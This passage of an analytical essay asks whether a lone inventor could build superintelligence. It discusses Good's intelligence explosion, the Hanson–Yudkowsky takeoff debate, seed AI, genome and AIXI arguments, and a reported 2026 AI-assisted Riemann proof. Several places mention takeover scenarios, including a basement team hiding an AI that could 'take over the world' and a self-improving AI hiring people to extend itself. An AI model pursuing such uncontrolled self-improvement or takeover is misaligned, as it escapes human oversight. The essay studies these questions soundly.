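# Could one person take AI from first idea to superintelligence?

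## The scenario and what counts as one person

The one-person scenario is the hypothesis that one person, working alone, could take artificial intelligence (AI) from a first idea to superintelligence using only knowledge, software and machines that anyone can obtain or rent. It comes from writing about the "Singularity" that goes back to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen once a machine became better than people at designing machines. Some later authors imagined a handful of programmers writing the decisive program, and a few imagined just one. Most analysts think the one-person version is unlikely, mainly because large systems have needed many people. A minority think the core of intelligence is simple, in which case the number of people matters much less.

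Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. The gap between them can be large. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* points out that a machine as capable as an average person would be an AGI but not a superintelligence. It also notes that experts have no agreed test for AGI. That is a good reason to end the scenario at superintelligence, because there is less room to argue about whether someone has reached it.

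"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik contrasts a "hard" takeoff, in which one computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, with a "soft" one, in which AI transforms society as a whole more continuously. Both terms describe how fast the takeoff is and how many actors are involved. The one-person scenario requires a takeoff with a single actor at its centre. The takeoff need not be fast, but each extra year gives someone else a chance to reach superintelligence first.

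Programmers make most modern AI systems by writing a learning procedure rather than writing the system's rules one by one. In training, that procedure adjusts a large set of numbers by working through examples or practice. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

### From Good's argument to the seed AI

Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing. He first gave his argument in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design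 a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat observes that quotations of the passage usually drop a condition. Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He seems to have changed his mind about the intelligence explosion later, as his long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat.

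Good's inference does not depend on how many people build the first machine, but the number affects how secure the inference is. Good compared his machine with any single man. If ten thousand engineers built it, a machine somewhat better than the best of them would still be only one designer, and it may need many copies of itself, or great speed, to outpace the industry that made it. If one person built it, a machine better than its maker would already be better than the project's entire design staff. Within the project, the handover from human to machine is therefore easiest to believe in the one-person case. Whether one person could get a machine that far is a separate question that Good's argument does not address.

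The word "Singularity" has a different origin, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described in a 2011 debate transcribed in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By his account, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to write a story about a human who becomes more intelligent through a brain-computer interface. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anybody else could write it. Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which he could no longer model the future because it contained minds smarter than his own. In that sense, the word describes a limit on prediction. It doesn't specify who builds the smarter mind or imply that technology in general is speeding up, the meaning that many people attach to it through the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

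The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took its name in 2000 from Vinge's word "singularity", but it worked on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It studied the kind that Yudkowsky thought purest and fastest, in which an AI rewrites its own source code. That process starts with a seed AI, a first program that is less able than its later versions but is built to improve itself.

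A seed AI requires less human work than Good's machine. Good's machine already surpasses every human at everything when the explosion starts, so its makers must get it all the way to superhuman ability. The makers of a seed AI can stop earlier, at the self-improvement threshold, where the program can continue its own development without human researchers. One person might be able to do the human share of the work if that threshold is low, but if it is close to the ability of a whole research field, a seed AI would take almost as much human work as Good's machine.

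### A brain in a box in a basement

The best-known picture of a small beginning comes from the same 2011 debate, which Yudkowsky held with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to visualise "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. He was describing an AI programming team, much like the teams then trying to create AGI, although people who use the phrase now often have a lone inventor in mind. In his scenario, the team finds some new deep insights, combines them with insights other scientists have published, works in its basement for a while, and comes out with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

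Later in the evening Yudkowsky added that the first such AI might also use published software libraries, while remaining a one-of-a-kind prototype from a single research project. He saw the AI problem as a matter of finding bright enough researchers, bringing them together, and not requiring them to show results within two years. An audience member asked whether the basement team would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that they were not planning to have any windows in the basement.

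The basement stands for locality, the idea that one project could pull ahead of everyone else combined. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that could happen, and the size of the project was barely part of their dispute. Hanson compared the idea to Captain Nemo, the character who invents submarine technology on an island while the rest of the world lags behind, but he said even Nemo had "a couple of people" with him. The one-person scenario is therefore stricter than the source most often quoted for it, and an argument that a small team could do the job does not show that one person could.

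An exchange two years older comes much closer to the strict version. In June 2009, users of the web forum LessWrong were discussing whether to rebuild Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat. One of them, asciilifeform, had recently read RWallace (2009), *Why safety is not safe*, and agreed with its argument that technological stagnation is deadlier than the vivid risks of new technology. asciilifeform predicted that a bored teenager would build the first AGI in their parents' basement. Another commenter replied that AGI was a really hard problem and that, if anyone solved it, it would be a team of geniuses after years of work. asciilifeform then asked why AGI should be beyond one intelligent person with a modern computer and a sufficiently unorthodox idea.

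The commenter answered that breakthroughs differ in kind. A few core insights can settle some problems, as with Einstein in the patent office, while others take a big collective effort, like the Human Genome Project. The commenter thought AGI was the second kind, and also pointed out that people other than its founder wrote most of the Linux operating system. One reply to the Linux comparison was that no law of nature requires a cause to be as large as its consequences. In a separate reply, asciilifeform guessed that creating the first artificial mind would be more like a mathematician's moment of insight than like building a pyramid.

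asciilifeform offered a single piece of evidence for that guess, which was that several very large AGI projects had failed. It is weak evidence, and another participant saw why. If AGI takes a deep insight and also a pyramid's worth of labour, projects that had the labour and lacked the insight would have failed in just the same way. "Fair enough," asciilifeform wrote back. "It may very well take both." The exchange also has a gap that neither side addressed at length. asciilifeform's question was about AGI. A person who built one would still have to get from there to superintelligence, and the commenter who brought up Linux made only the preliminary point that somebody must first bring the program up to the level at which it can improve itself.

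### What counts as one person

In the one-person scenario, a single human does all the new human work from the first idea to superintelligence, using only what anyone can obtain or rent.

The definition counts only "new" work, meaning what people do for the project itself, and leaves out work that was already finished and open to all. Tomasik roughly estimates that Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took 15 people about four years, using existing tools that millions of others had developed. That is about 60 person-years, where a person-year is the work one person does in one year. If the work behind the existing tools also counted, including the design of the processor and the programming language, every software project would have millions of members and it would be meaningless to ask whether one person could do it alone. The definition also requires that anyone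 could obtain or rent the inputs. This rules out an employee who takes home a company's private model, because that employee starts with something other people can't get.

Four other situations resemble the scenario and are easy to confuse with it.

The scenario closest to one person working alone is a small team. The two differ in more than size, because five people can have five specialities and catch one another's mistakes, and one person can do neither. Most arguments for a local takeoff require only a team of that size.

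A person can also add the last idea to a field's work. An example from the 2011 debate is whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a computer model of it. Hanson granted that an emulation might be useless until it is almost exactly right and then work as well as a person. Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory that builds the first correct scanner out of technology from around the world, and finishes first because it put in one extra year. If that laboratory were one scientist, newspapers would credit a single inventor even though thousands of other people had done nearly all the work.

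Another case is the founder who commands thousands of people. Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. His group publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson chose Engelbart as the person who had come closest to such a plan of self-improving tools. The vision was largely Engelbart's, but the working systems came from a skilled team, which dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

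The hardest case to classify is a person who directs AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing code. This person meets the literal definition as long as anyone could rent the same agents, because the agents' labour is not human work. In the older writing, one person has to hold the design in mind and produce the program, whereas a person directing agents may only have to choose among proposals. It therefore makes sense to treat this as a separate variety of the scenario, with its own strengths and weaknesses. If the agents supply the first idea and all the later ones, and the human only pays for them, then AI has developed itself and the case no longer fits the scenario.

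Somebody who builds on libraries that thousands of programmers wrote still counts as one person, for the same reason that Watson's team numbered 15. So does somebody who rents compute, since a data centre's staff do the same work for every customer. A person may also buy an existing collection of training examples, but one who pays a hundred people to write new examples for the project has a staff of 101, even if the task is dull. Strangers who send in improvements to a program that its author has posted online are also doing new work on it, so an inventor who accepts their improvements no longer counts as one person.

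Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, a trained AI model whose numerical parameters anyone can copy and modify, and improves it until it becomes superintelligent. The rule about inputs allows this because the model is available to all, but the person may not have supplied the first idea. If the model was already close to the self-improvement threshold and the person's change pushed it across, this is again the person with the last idea, and the credit belongs mostly to the company that trained the model. If the person has a new design for a mind and uses the model as a source of ready-made knowledge, as an earlier inventor might have used an encyclopedia, the case fits the scenario. A workable test is to take away the person's contribution and ask how far the remainder is from superintelligence. If it is close, the credit belongs to the field. The test will not settle some intermediate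 cases.

The same test applies to papers published during the project. A ten-year project will draw on other people's papers from those years, and the definition permits that. But if the decisive idea comes from a paper published in the ninth year, every reader of that paper had the idea too, and the lone inventor can claim only to have been the fastest to use it.

One last case arises after the threshold. Tomasik, following the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, thinks an ambitious AI would do better to sell its services on the market than to attempt everything itself. It could then use the money to hire people. The strict scenario still holds if the AI buys only electricity and computer time, but it fails if the AI hires researchers to improve its design, because humans other than the inventor are again doing new work on the project, even though the inventor never recruited anyone.

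### Five premises

For the scenario to come true, five things have to hold together.

1. **Theory.** Whatever people still do not know about building a general intelligence is small enough for one person to find.
2. **Software.** One person can write the necessary program, or borrow the parts of it that already exist.
3. **Compute.** That person can afford the calculation needed to train and run it, including the failed attempts along the way.
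4. **Self-improvement.** The program reaches the threshold at which it can continue its own development, and continues as far as superintelligence without stalling somewhere on the way.
5. **Time.** All of this fits into one person's working life and finishes before a rival gets there.

A sceptic needs to refute only one of these five premises, which looks easy. The premises are not independent, however, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong chance that all five hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise taken alone has a one in five chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about one in three thousand. But if the existence of a simple theory raised the chance of each of the other four to seven in ten, the chance of all five would be 0.2 × 0.7⁴, about 0.048, or roughly one in twenty. That is 150 times higher,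 though the starting odds for each premise are the same. Disagreement about the whole scenario can therefore come almost entirely from disagreement about how the premises depend on one another.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the clearest case for a strong connection. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not have. If he is right, the program would be short, because one general design could learn industrial design or the control of a new robot by itself, as a human brain does, without separate development work for each field. Training would also take little computing power; Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card might be enough for an AGI that works at human level and speed. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, he expects that getting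 from there to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. One person could easily do the work at the low end of that range, but the high end would take a whole career, which would be a strong reason to hire others.

Two things weaken the connection. First, a theory can be short to state but impractical to run. Tomasik's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an optimal general intelligence, which most AI researchers regard as useless for building an AGI because it would need an astronomical amount of computation. A simple theory makes the compute premise easier to meet only if it is also efficient, and making it efficient may take most of the work.

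The other problem is that if a theory is simple enough for one person to find, other people can find it too. Byrnes expects that once people know and have developed the new method, tens of thousands of them will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. A simpler theory would therefore mean less work for the lone inventor but more competitors. Byrnes also starts counting person-years only when the new approach is already doing something impressive, and he expects that approach to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Someone who did the remaining work alone would have inherited the first idea from a community, and would be closer to the person with the last idea than to the inventor of the strict scenario.

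### Who thinks it likely

Opinions about the exact one-person version are scarce, but those about small, local projects in general are easier to find. A one-person project is a small project, so anyone who gives that class a low probability must give the one-person case a probability at least as low.

Hanson told the Jane Street audience that the basement story had "a small chance" of being right and that somebody ought to work on it, but he disagreed with people who thought it the most likely outcome. His main reason was that he thought a mind's power came more from its accumulated content than from clever architecture. Tomasik, in an essay much of which dates from 2014, calls a soft takeoff more likely but doesn't rule out a harder one. He moved to that view after a friend argued that computing power severely limits human-level minds. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who argues that people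 have to specialise as knowledge accumulates, so a project needs specialists in many areas, and this sets a lower limit on the size of any group able to get far ahead. The group can hire the people it lacks, but then it is no longer small. Of these objections, Sandberg's applies most directly to a one-person project.

On the other side, Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he saw very strong reason to expect a localised intelligence explosion, started by a team. Byrnes expects one too. asciilifeform thought the teenager was more likely to succeed than a "sclerotic NASA-like bureaucracy". This compares two unlikely routes and gives no probability for either.

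The claim that "most analysts" reject the scenario is hard to verify. Byrnes makes the most direct statement, writing that the vast majority of AI safety and alignment researchers place the old story somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He disagrees with these researchers, so he has no motive to exaggerate their number. But he is giving his impression rather than poll results, both here and when he estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. The story he says they reject also combines a small team with very little compute, a takeoff within months at most, and human extinction. A researcher could reject it because of the extinction alone and have no settled view on how many people the early stages require.

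The written arguments are better evidence than the head count, but the older ones share an assumption that is now outdated. Sandberg assumed that a project lacking a skill must recruit a human who has it, which was reasonable at the time. But someone who can rent the skill from an AI agent doesn't need to add another person to the group.

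## Whether the theory is small enough for one person to find

A lone inventor can pay for skills that other people already have, but not for ideas that no one has had yet. The first premise of the one-person scenario is that few such ideas are still needed to get from AI to superintelligence. People who believe this have argued mostly from biology that a fairly short recipe for general intelligence must exist, because a fairly short set of genetic instructions builds a human brain, and human brains are generally intelligent. People who agree that the recipe exists disagree about whether one person could find it.

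### The argument from the genome

At the Jane Street debate in 2011, Yudkowsky said the human genome is about 750 megabytes, most of it junk. The genome has roughly three billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store. That gives six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The useful part has to cover the liver, the skin and the immune system as well as the brain.

John Carmack, who made his name programming video games at id Software, later founded the AGI start-up Keen Technologies. In Dallas Innovates' 2023 *Exclusive Q&A*, he guessed that the brain's share of the genome is something like 40 megabytes, and added that even this is not tightly coded. He also put the brain at about 86 billion neurons, with perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. Forty megabytes is 320 million bits, so there are about 300,000 connections for every bit of DNA that could describe them.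 The genome is therefore too small to list every connection. It can only hold rules for growing the connections and changing them with experience, which is roughly what a programmer writes when designing a learning system.

Byrnes's version of the argument depends less on the exact number. He points out that people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and the pores in the nucleus of every cell. He puts most of the weight on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he takes the whole sheet to be more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent science, computers and rockets without any change to the design, though nothing on the African savannah had called for them. (Byrnes's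 list also includes farming, and one reader objected that farming grew quite directly out of the ways hunter-gatherers already tended wild plants.)

Nobody knows how the cortex learns. There are dozens of conflicting theories of what its six layers are for, and the simulations built on them are rudimentary. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory could run as a program with all the abilities of a human cortex. No such program exists, so at least one important idea about learning is still missing.

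Yudkowsky guessed that about ten ideas are missing, though the same evening he allowed that only one or two might be important. Carmack guessed half a dozen, on the grounds that the previous decade's progress had come from a handful of relatively simple techniques, none of which required mathematical wizardry. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, had given him a list of about 40 research papers that he said contained 90 per cent of what mattered, and Carmack read them all. That is decent evidence that one person could learn the theory known in the early 2020s, but it doesn't show how much theory is still missing.

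Carmack, one of the best-known believers in a small theory, thought the field was far more likely to find it than he was. He gave a 60 per cent chance that somebody would show "clear signs of life" of AGI by 2030, but when he described his own venture as a bet, he spoke of a chance of a couple of per cent. He said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories.

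### Why a short recipe may be hard to find or use

The genome argument limits how long the answer is, but not how much work it takes to find. There are 2 to the power of 320 million different files of 40 megabytes, and almost all of them are useless. Evolution searched by varying animals for hundreds of millions of years. A researcher can do much better than that by understanding the problem, but the length of the file is a poor guide to how hard the problem is to understand.

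The 40 megabytes may also be an undercount. A computer program can be short because its language has powerful built-in commands, and DNA similarly relies on the living cell to read it. One of Byrnes's commenters guessed that parts of the brain's algorithm lie outside the genes, in machinery that assembles those parts as the brain develops. A programmer who copied only the genetic part would have to write a replacement for the rest, though some of it may be housekeeping that a computer doesn't need, and nobody yet knows how much.

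A newborn has its complete genome but can't do research. Becoming a scientist takes about two decades of contact with the world and with other people's knowledge. A short learning program might need just as much experience before it did anything that would persuade its inventor to keep going.

A recipe can also be short, complete and impossible to follow. Hutter's AIXI is the standard example. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It isn't given a description of its world, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and discards those whose output doesn't match what it has seen so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 1/2ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the observations, the shorter one gets 1,024 times as much weight, which is a precise form of the rule that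 simpler explanations are better. AIXI then calculates the weighted average of future reward for each available action, assuming that its later choices will also be the best ones, and takes the action with the highest average.

The full definition fits on a line or two of mathematical notation, but no computer can carry it out. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever produce its next output. Hutter also defined a restricted version that considers only programs of up to L bits and lets each run for t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2ᴸ steps for every action. If L is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, 2ᴸ is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

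One person found AIXI, so in a sense a single mind has already produced a complete theory of general intelligence. However, that theory has no efficient approximation. The brain runs on a practical amount of hardware, though nobody can explain how it works. A lone inventor needs a method that is both known and practical to run, and neither example shows that finding one would be easy.

The number of separate ideas also matters. Suppose 5,000 researchers found six major ideas in ten years. That is more than 8,000 person-years per idea, while a working life is about 40 years. Averages like this exaggerate the difficulty for an exceptional person, since a few people have most of the big ideas. Still, six unrelated insights would be a lot to expect of anyone. A lone inventor would have a better chance if Byrnes is right than if Carmack is, because Byrnes expects a single core, and someone who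 understood it would get much of the rest with little extra work.

### Architecture and content

Hanson doubted that a core of this kind explains much, because he thought a mind's content (its knowledge and skills) mattered more than its architecture (its general design). He compared a mind to New York City, which has an overall design but could not be reproduced by copying its street grid onto an empty plain.

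Hanson made a related argument about Engelbart's self-improving tools in the 2008 part of his exchange with Yudkowsky. Engelbart already had most of the big ideas. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Among the conditions that Hanson said could let one competitor get far ahead of the rest was "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices more than on many small ones. The one-person scenario needs AI to be very lumpy, but Hanson expected insights to follow something like a power law, with a few of wide scope and a great many narrow ones.

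His favourite evidence came from Douglas Lenat. After building Eurisko, Lenat concluded that design was overrated and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand until a program had enough knowledge to read and ask questions for itself. Cyc stores facts as relations. For example, "Bob is an engineer" becomes a "works as" link between an entry for Bob and an entry for engineers. A separate program draws chains of logical conclusions from these links. By 2023 Cyc's company was advertising 25 million such statements and 40,000 kinds of relation. Later estimates put the project at around 2,000 person-years of labour and 200 million dollars. If general intelligence required that much labour, one person would need about fifty careers to do it.

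Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that Cyc had almost no chance. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic but no knowledge of the real world, because a word like "engineer" in Cyc had meaning only for the people who read it.

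He was right about Cyc. The company still has customers, who can inspect the steps behind each of its conclusions, but machine learning has overtaken it at nearly everything, and the leading AI systems don't use its database. By 2011 Hanson himself conceded that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format. Most of Hanson's argument still holds, because a machine may need content even though Cyc's failure shows that typing in facts was a bad way to supply it.

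Yudkowsky's own argument for architecture compared people with chimpanzees. Other animals had been surviving for millions of years longer than people, but people overtook them all because human brains work differently. Chimpanzees could not compete with people no matter how much know-how they accumulated. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought most of the difference was in the algorithms.

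Hanson replied by imagining people with better-designed minds who are left in a forest with no contact with anyone else. He expected ordinary people to outcompete them easily, because ordinary people have everything their society has built up since humans acquired language.

I think both claims are probably right and compatible. Architecture decides whether a mind can absorb content at all, which is why a library doesn't help a chimpanzee. Content accounts for much of the rest of a mind's ability, since a genius without a library would have to start from fire and stone tools. A lone inventor's chances therefore depend on how much content costs. In 2008 the only method available was to pay people to enter it. If a program can read it instead, anyone can use the existing libraries, and the expense shifts from human labour to computing power.

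### Which debater predicted better

In 2023 a reviewer read the debate's 700-odd pages and scored each prediction that events had tested by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by the outcome. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, more weakly, on his expectation that AI would arrive before computer models of scanned brains. Hanson won on his expectation that AI designs would converge enough for separate projects to share what their systems learned and borrow one another's improvements. He also won on the importance of computing power, which Yudkowsky had played down. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that a reader who weighted the predictions differently could fairly call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

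The reviewer had the most trouble scoring the predictions that matter most for the size of the theory. On the number of insights, the reviewer leaned towards Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a hundred little things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the key idea of the transformer, the network design behind both models, was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mostly in computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas.

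Another reader thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson on a more basic point. Hanson had admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need a lot of separate engineering for different skills. On that view, deep learning, in which one large network learns many skills from examples, shouldn't have worked nearly as well as it did. Yudkowsky has claimed deep learning's performance as a success for his side. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, and can design cars anyway. The reviewer searched the text of the debate for that remark and couldn't find it. One commenter concluded that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after the results are in, the prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

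The two sides also disagree about which examples are typical. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of human Go knowledge had been unnecessary. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far more to keep track of, started from records of human play.

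Large language models partly support both Yudkowsky's side and Hanson's. Carmack noted that the core program behind a system like GPT-3 is small, as Yudkowsky's side would expect. But GPT-3 also has 175 billion learned numbers, which at two bytes each fill 350 gigabytes, nearly 9,000 times Carmack's estimate for the brain's share of DNA. Hanson's side would expect both this quantity of learned content and the vast amount of human writing needed to train it. The division of labour in the big companies also supports Hanson's side. The report on Google's PaLM 2 model credited more people with work on the data (18) than with work on the architecture.

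This somewhat favors the one-person scenario. The part that people have to think of turned out to be small, and a machine can learn the rest, which is enormous, by itself from existing material. But thousands of people were looking for a simple design when the field found language models. Byrnes disagrees with most of his colleagues about whether a simpler or more powerful design is still to be found.

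### Whether the core is still missing

Byrnes thinks companies use enormous amounts of computing power and engineering to make up for the core that language models lack. He says the models' strength comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation gives them impressive abilities quickly, but he expects it to take them little further than what people already know. The design he has in mind would start knowing nothing and improve from there, as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, did in several board games. He thinks it would be hard to get this design to the level of a capable person, but that going far beyond that level would then take little extra research.

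One objection is that if a much better design existed, somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but offers some exceptions. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before anybody sold wheeled suitcases. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a fairly simple framework. Bitcoin could have appeared years before it did, and its inventor may have been one person. These cases show that a good idea can go unnoticed for a long time. But the suitcase is a weak comparison for AI, because thousands of well-paid people are looking for better AI designs and no similar effort went into putting wheels on suitcases.

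One commenter noted that several recent AI designs, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, perform about as well as transformers. A transformer looks back over all the earlier words when it processes a new one, whereas these designs carry forward a running summary. The commenter inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from making systems bigger. If so, a brilliant new architecture would gain its inventor very little.

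Somebody else replied that the shared bottleneck might be a property of the overall approach. I find that persuasive. These systems differ in how they pass information along, but they all learn by predicting the same kind of text, so we can't infer from their similar scores how a system that learned in another way would do. The scores are still evidence against one version of the lone-inventor story, in which somebody replaces a component of a language model and gets far ahead of everyone else.

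Other readers disputed Byrnes's biology. One cited the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. Another argued that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same thing, building a large predictive model of the world, and that language models lack some equivalent of the older brain regions beneath the cortex. On this view, AGI would be a language model with extra parts. The missing theory might then be quite small, perhaps small enough for one person to find. But that person would be finishing a machine that others had mostly built, and so would be closer to the person with the last idea than to the inventor in the strict scenario.

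Another complaint was that Byrnes is inconsistent, because he argues for something simpler than a language model by pointing to the brain, which is much messier. In a related exchange, another commenter pointed out that each main component of a language model takes a paragraph or a page to describe, and doubted that Byrnes expected his core to be shorter. "Simple(ish)" would then mean simple compared with the effort of turning language models into a superintelligence, which is a much weaker claim and easier to believe.

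Even if Byrnes is right that language models will stall, one reader saw no reason why that would bring the missing idea closer, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. The reply was that experiments using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime have only recently become cheap enough for many groups to try. That makes a discovery more likely in the next decade than in the last, whether by a lone researcher or by anyone else.

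### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as one more example of an idea that might exist without anyone having found it. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had won the long-standing million-dollar prize for a proof, and Byrnes's explanation was that the problem must be hard. He added that companies might have failed even if they had spent billions on it for a decade, and that the eventual proof might still be simple, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

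On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's AI model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, and 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later the proof had passed several independent checking programs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, adds that two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.

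*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in an easier setting, called function fields. One of the proofs, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, which is related to taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody knew how to carry the argument over. Alpöge had two different ideas working together in a toy problem, and he steered the work towards the real situation that resembled it. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example is a step that uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating one degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a weighted count of primes up to X, the chain should be √X links long, which is a thousand links for primes up to a million.

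Both of them had earlier work to start from. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. In October an AI system had also proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That summer, Jarred Sumner, who was not one of Anthropic's mathematicians, had asked Claude to settle the full hypothesis. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic, the attempt unintentionally produced a different new result about the zeta function. The write-up, Claude (2026), lists Claude as the author and credits it with both the argument and its verification. It credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

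This strengthens part of Byrnes's analogy. A proof existed, but very able people had failed to find it in 167 years of work, so the failure to find a theory of intelligence is weak evidence that there isn't one. Forecasters also did badly. Mowshowitz notes that the Metaculus forecast was 2035 a week before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Any count of the insights still missing from AI, or estimate of when they will arrive, deserves at least as much suspicion.

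So far, the evidence is less favorable to the suggestion that the answer might be simple. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable slop. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres's (2026) digest of the coverage, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But it is too early to treat this as settled, because the first proof of a theorem is often far from the shortest, and Alpöge expects a massive simplification. Some of the 17 million lines must also be known mathematics that nobody had yet translated into Lean. The October result is somewhat encouraging, since human experts have already unpacked that proof,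 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas behind the full proof will take years.

Byrnes's view of language models as tools is harder to defend. In 2025 he expected them to help find the next kind of AI only in the way that search engines and software libraries help, and he did not expect them to become autonomous researchers. That comparison doesn't fit a model that proposes the decisive step in a proof. One of his readers had anticipated this problem and suggested that models could learn to solve problems no human can solve, because training can use a program like Lean to reward correct proofs even when nobody knows the answer in advance. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't go far beyond existing human knowledge.

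He could still answer that Alpöge guided the work over months, so the model was not doing research on its own. He also said in 2025 that he wasn't sure he would care if language models did discover the next paradigm, because he was worried about what came after. And no program can check a theory of intelligence the way Lean checks a proof. A researcher can train a small version of a new design and see whether it learns, but that test is slower and noisier, and a minor bug can make a good idea fail. An AI that excels where a computer can check every step may be much worse at finding a new theory of learning.

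Alpöge worked for the company that built Claude and drew on recent results from elsewhere, so he was not strictly a lone inventor. But his case changes which assumptions the theory premise needs. Earlier writers assumed that a person who finds a theory can hold it in mind, which is why they counted megabytes and insights. At 50 pages a day, Alpöge would need almost 14 years to read the long version of his proof. If the theory of intelligence is similarly long, one person might direct its discovery without understanding it, and would have to rely on machines to turn it into a working program and diagnose the program's failures.

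## How much software has to be written

A person with a workable theory of intelligence would still need to turn it into a program that runs. The most common objection to the one-person scenario is that large software systems take hundreds or thousands of programmers, and a mind ought to be at least as hard to write as a web browser. How strong this objection is depends on how much of the mind programmers have to write, since the machine may learn some parts and programmers may be able to borrow others.

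### Turing's sixty programmers

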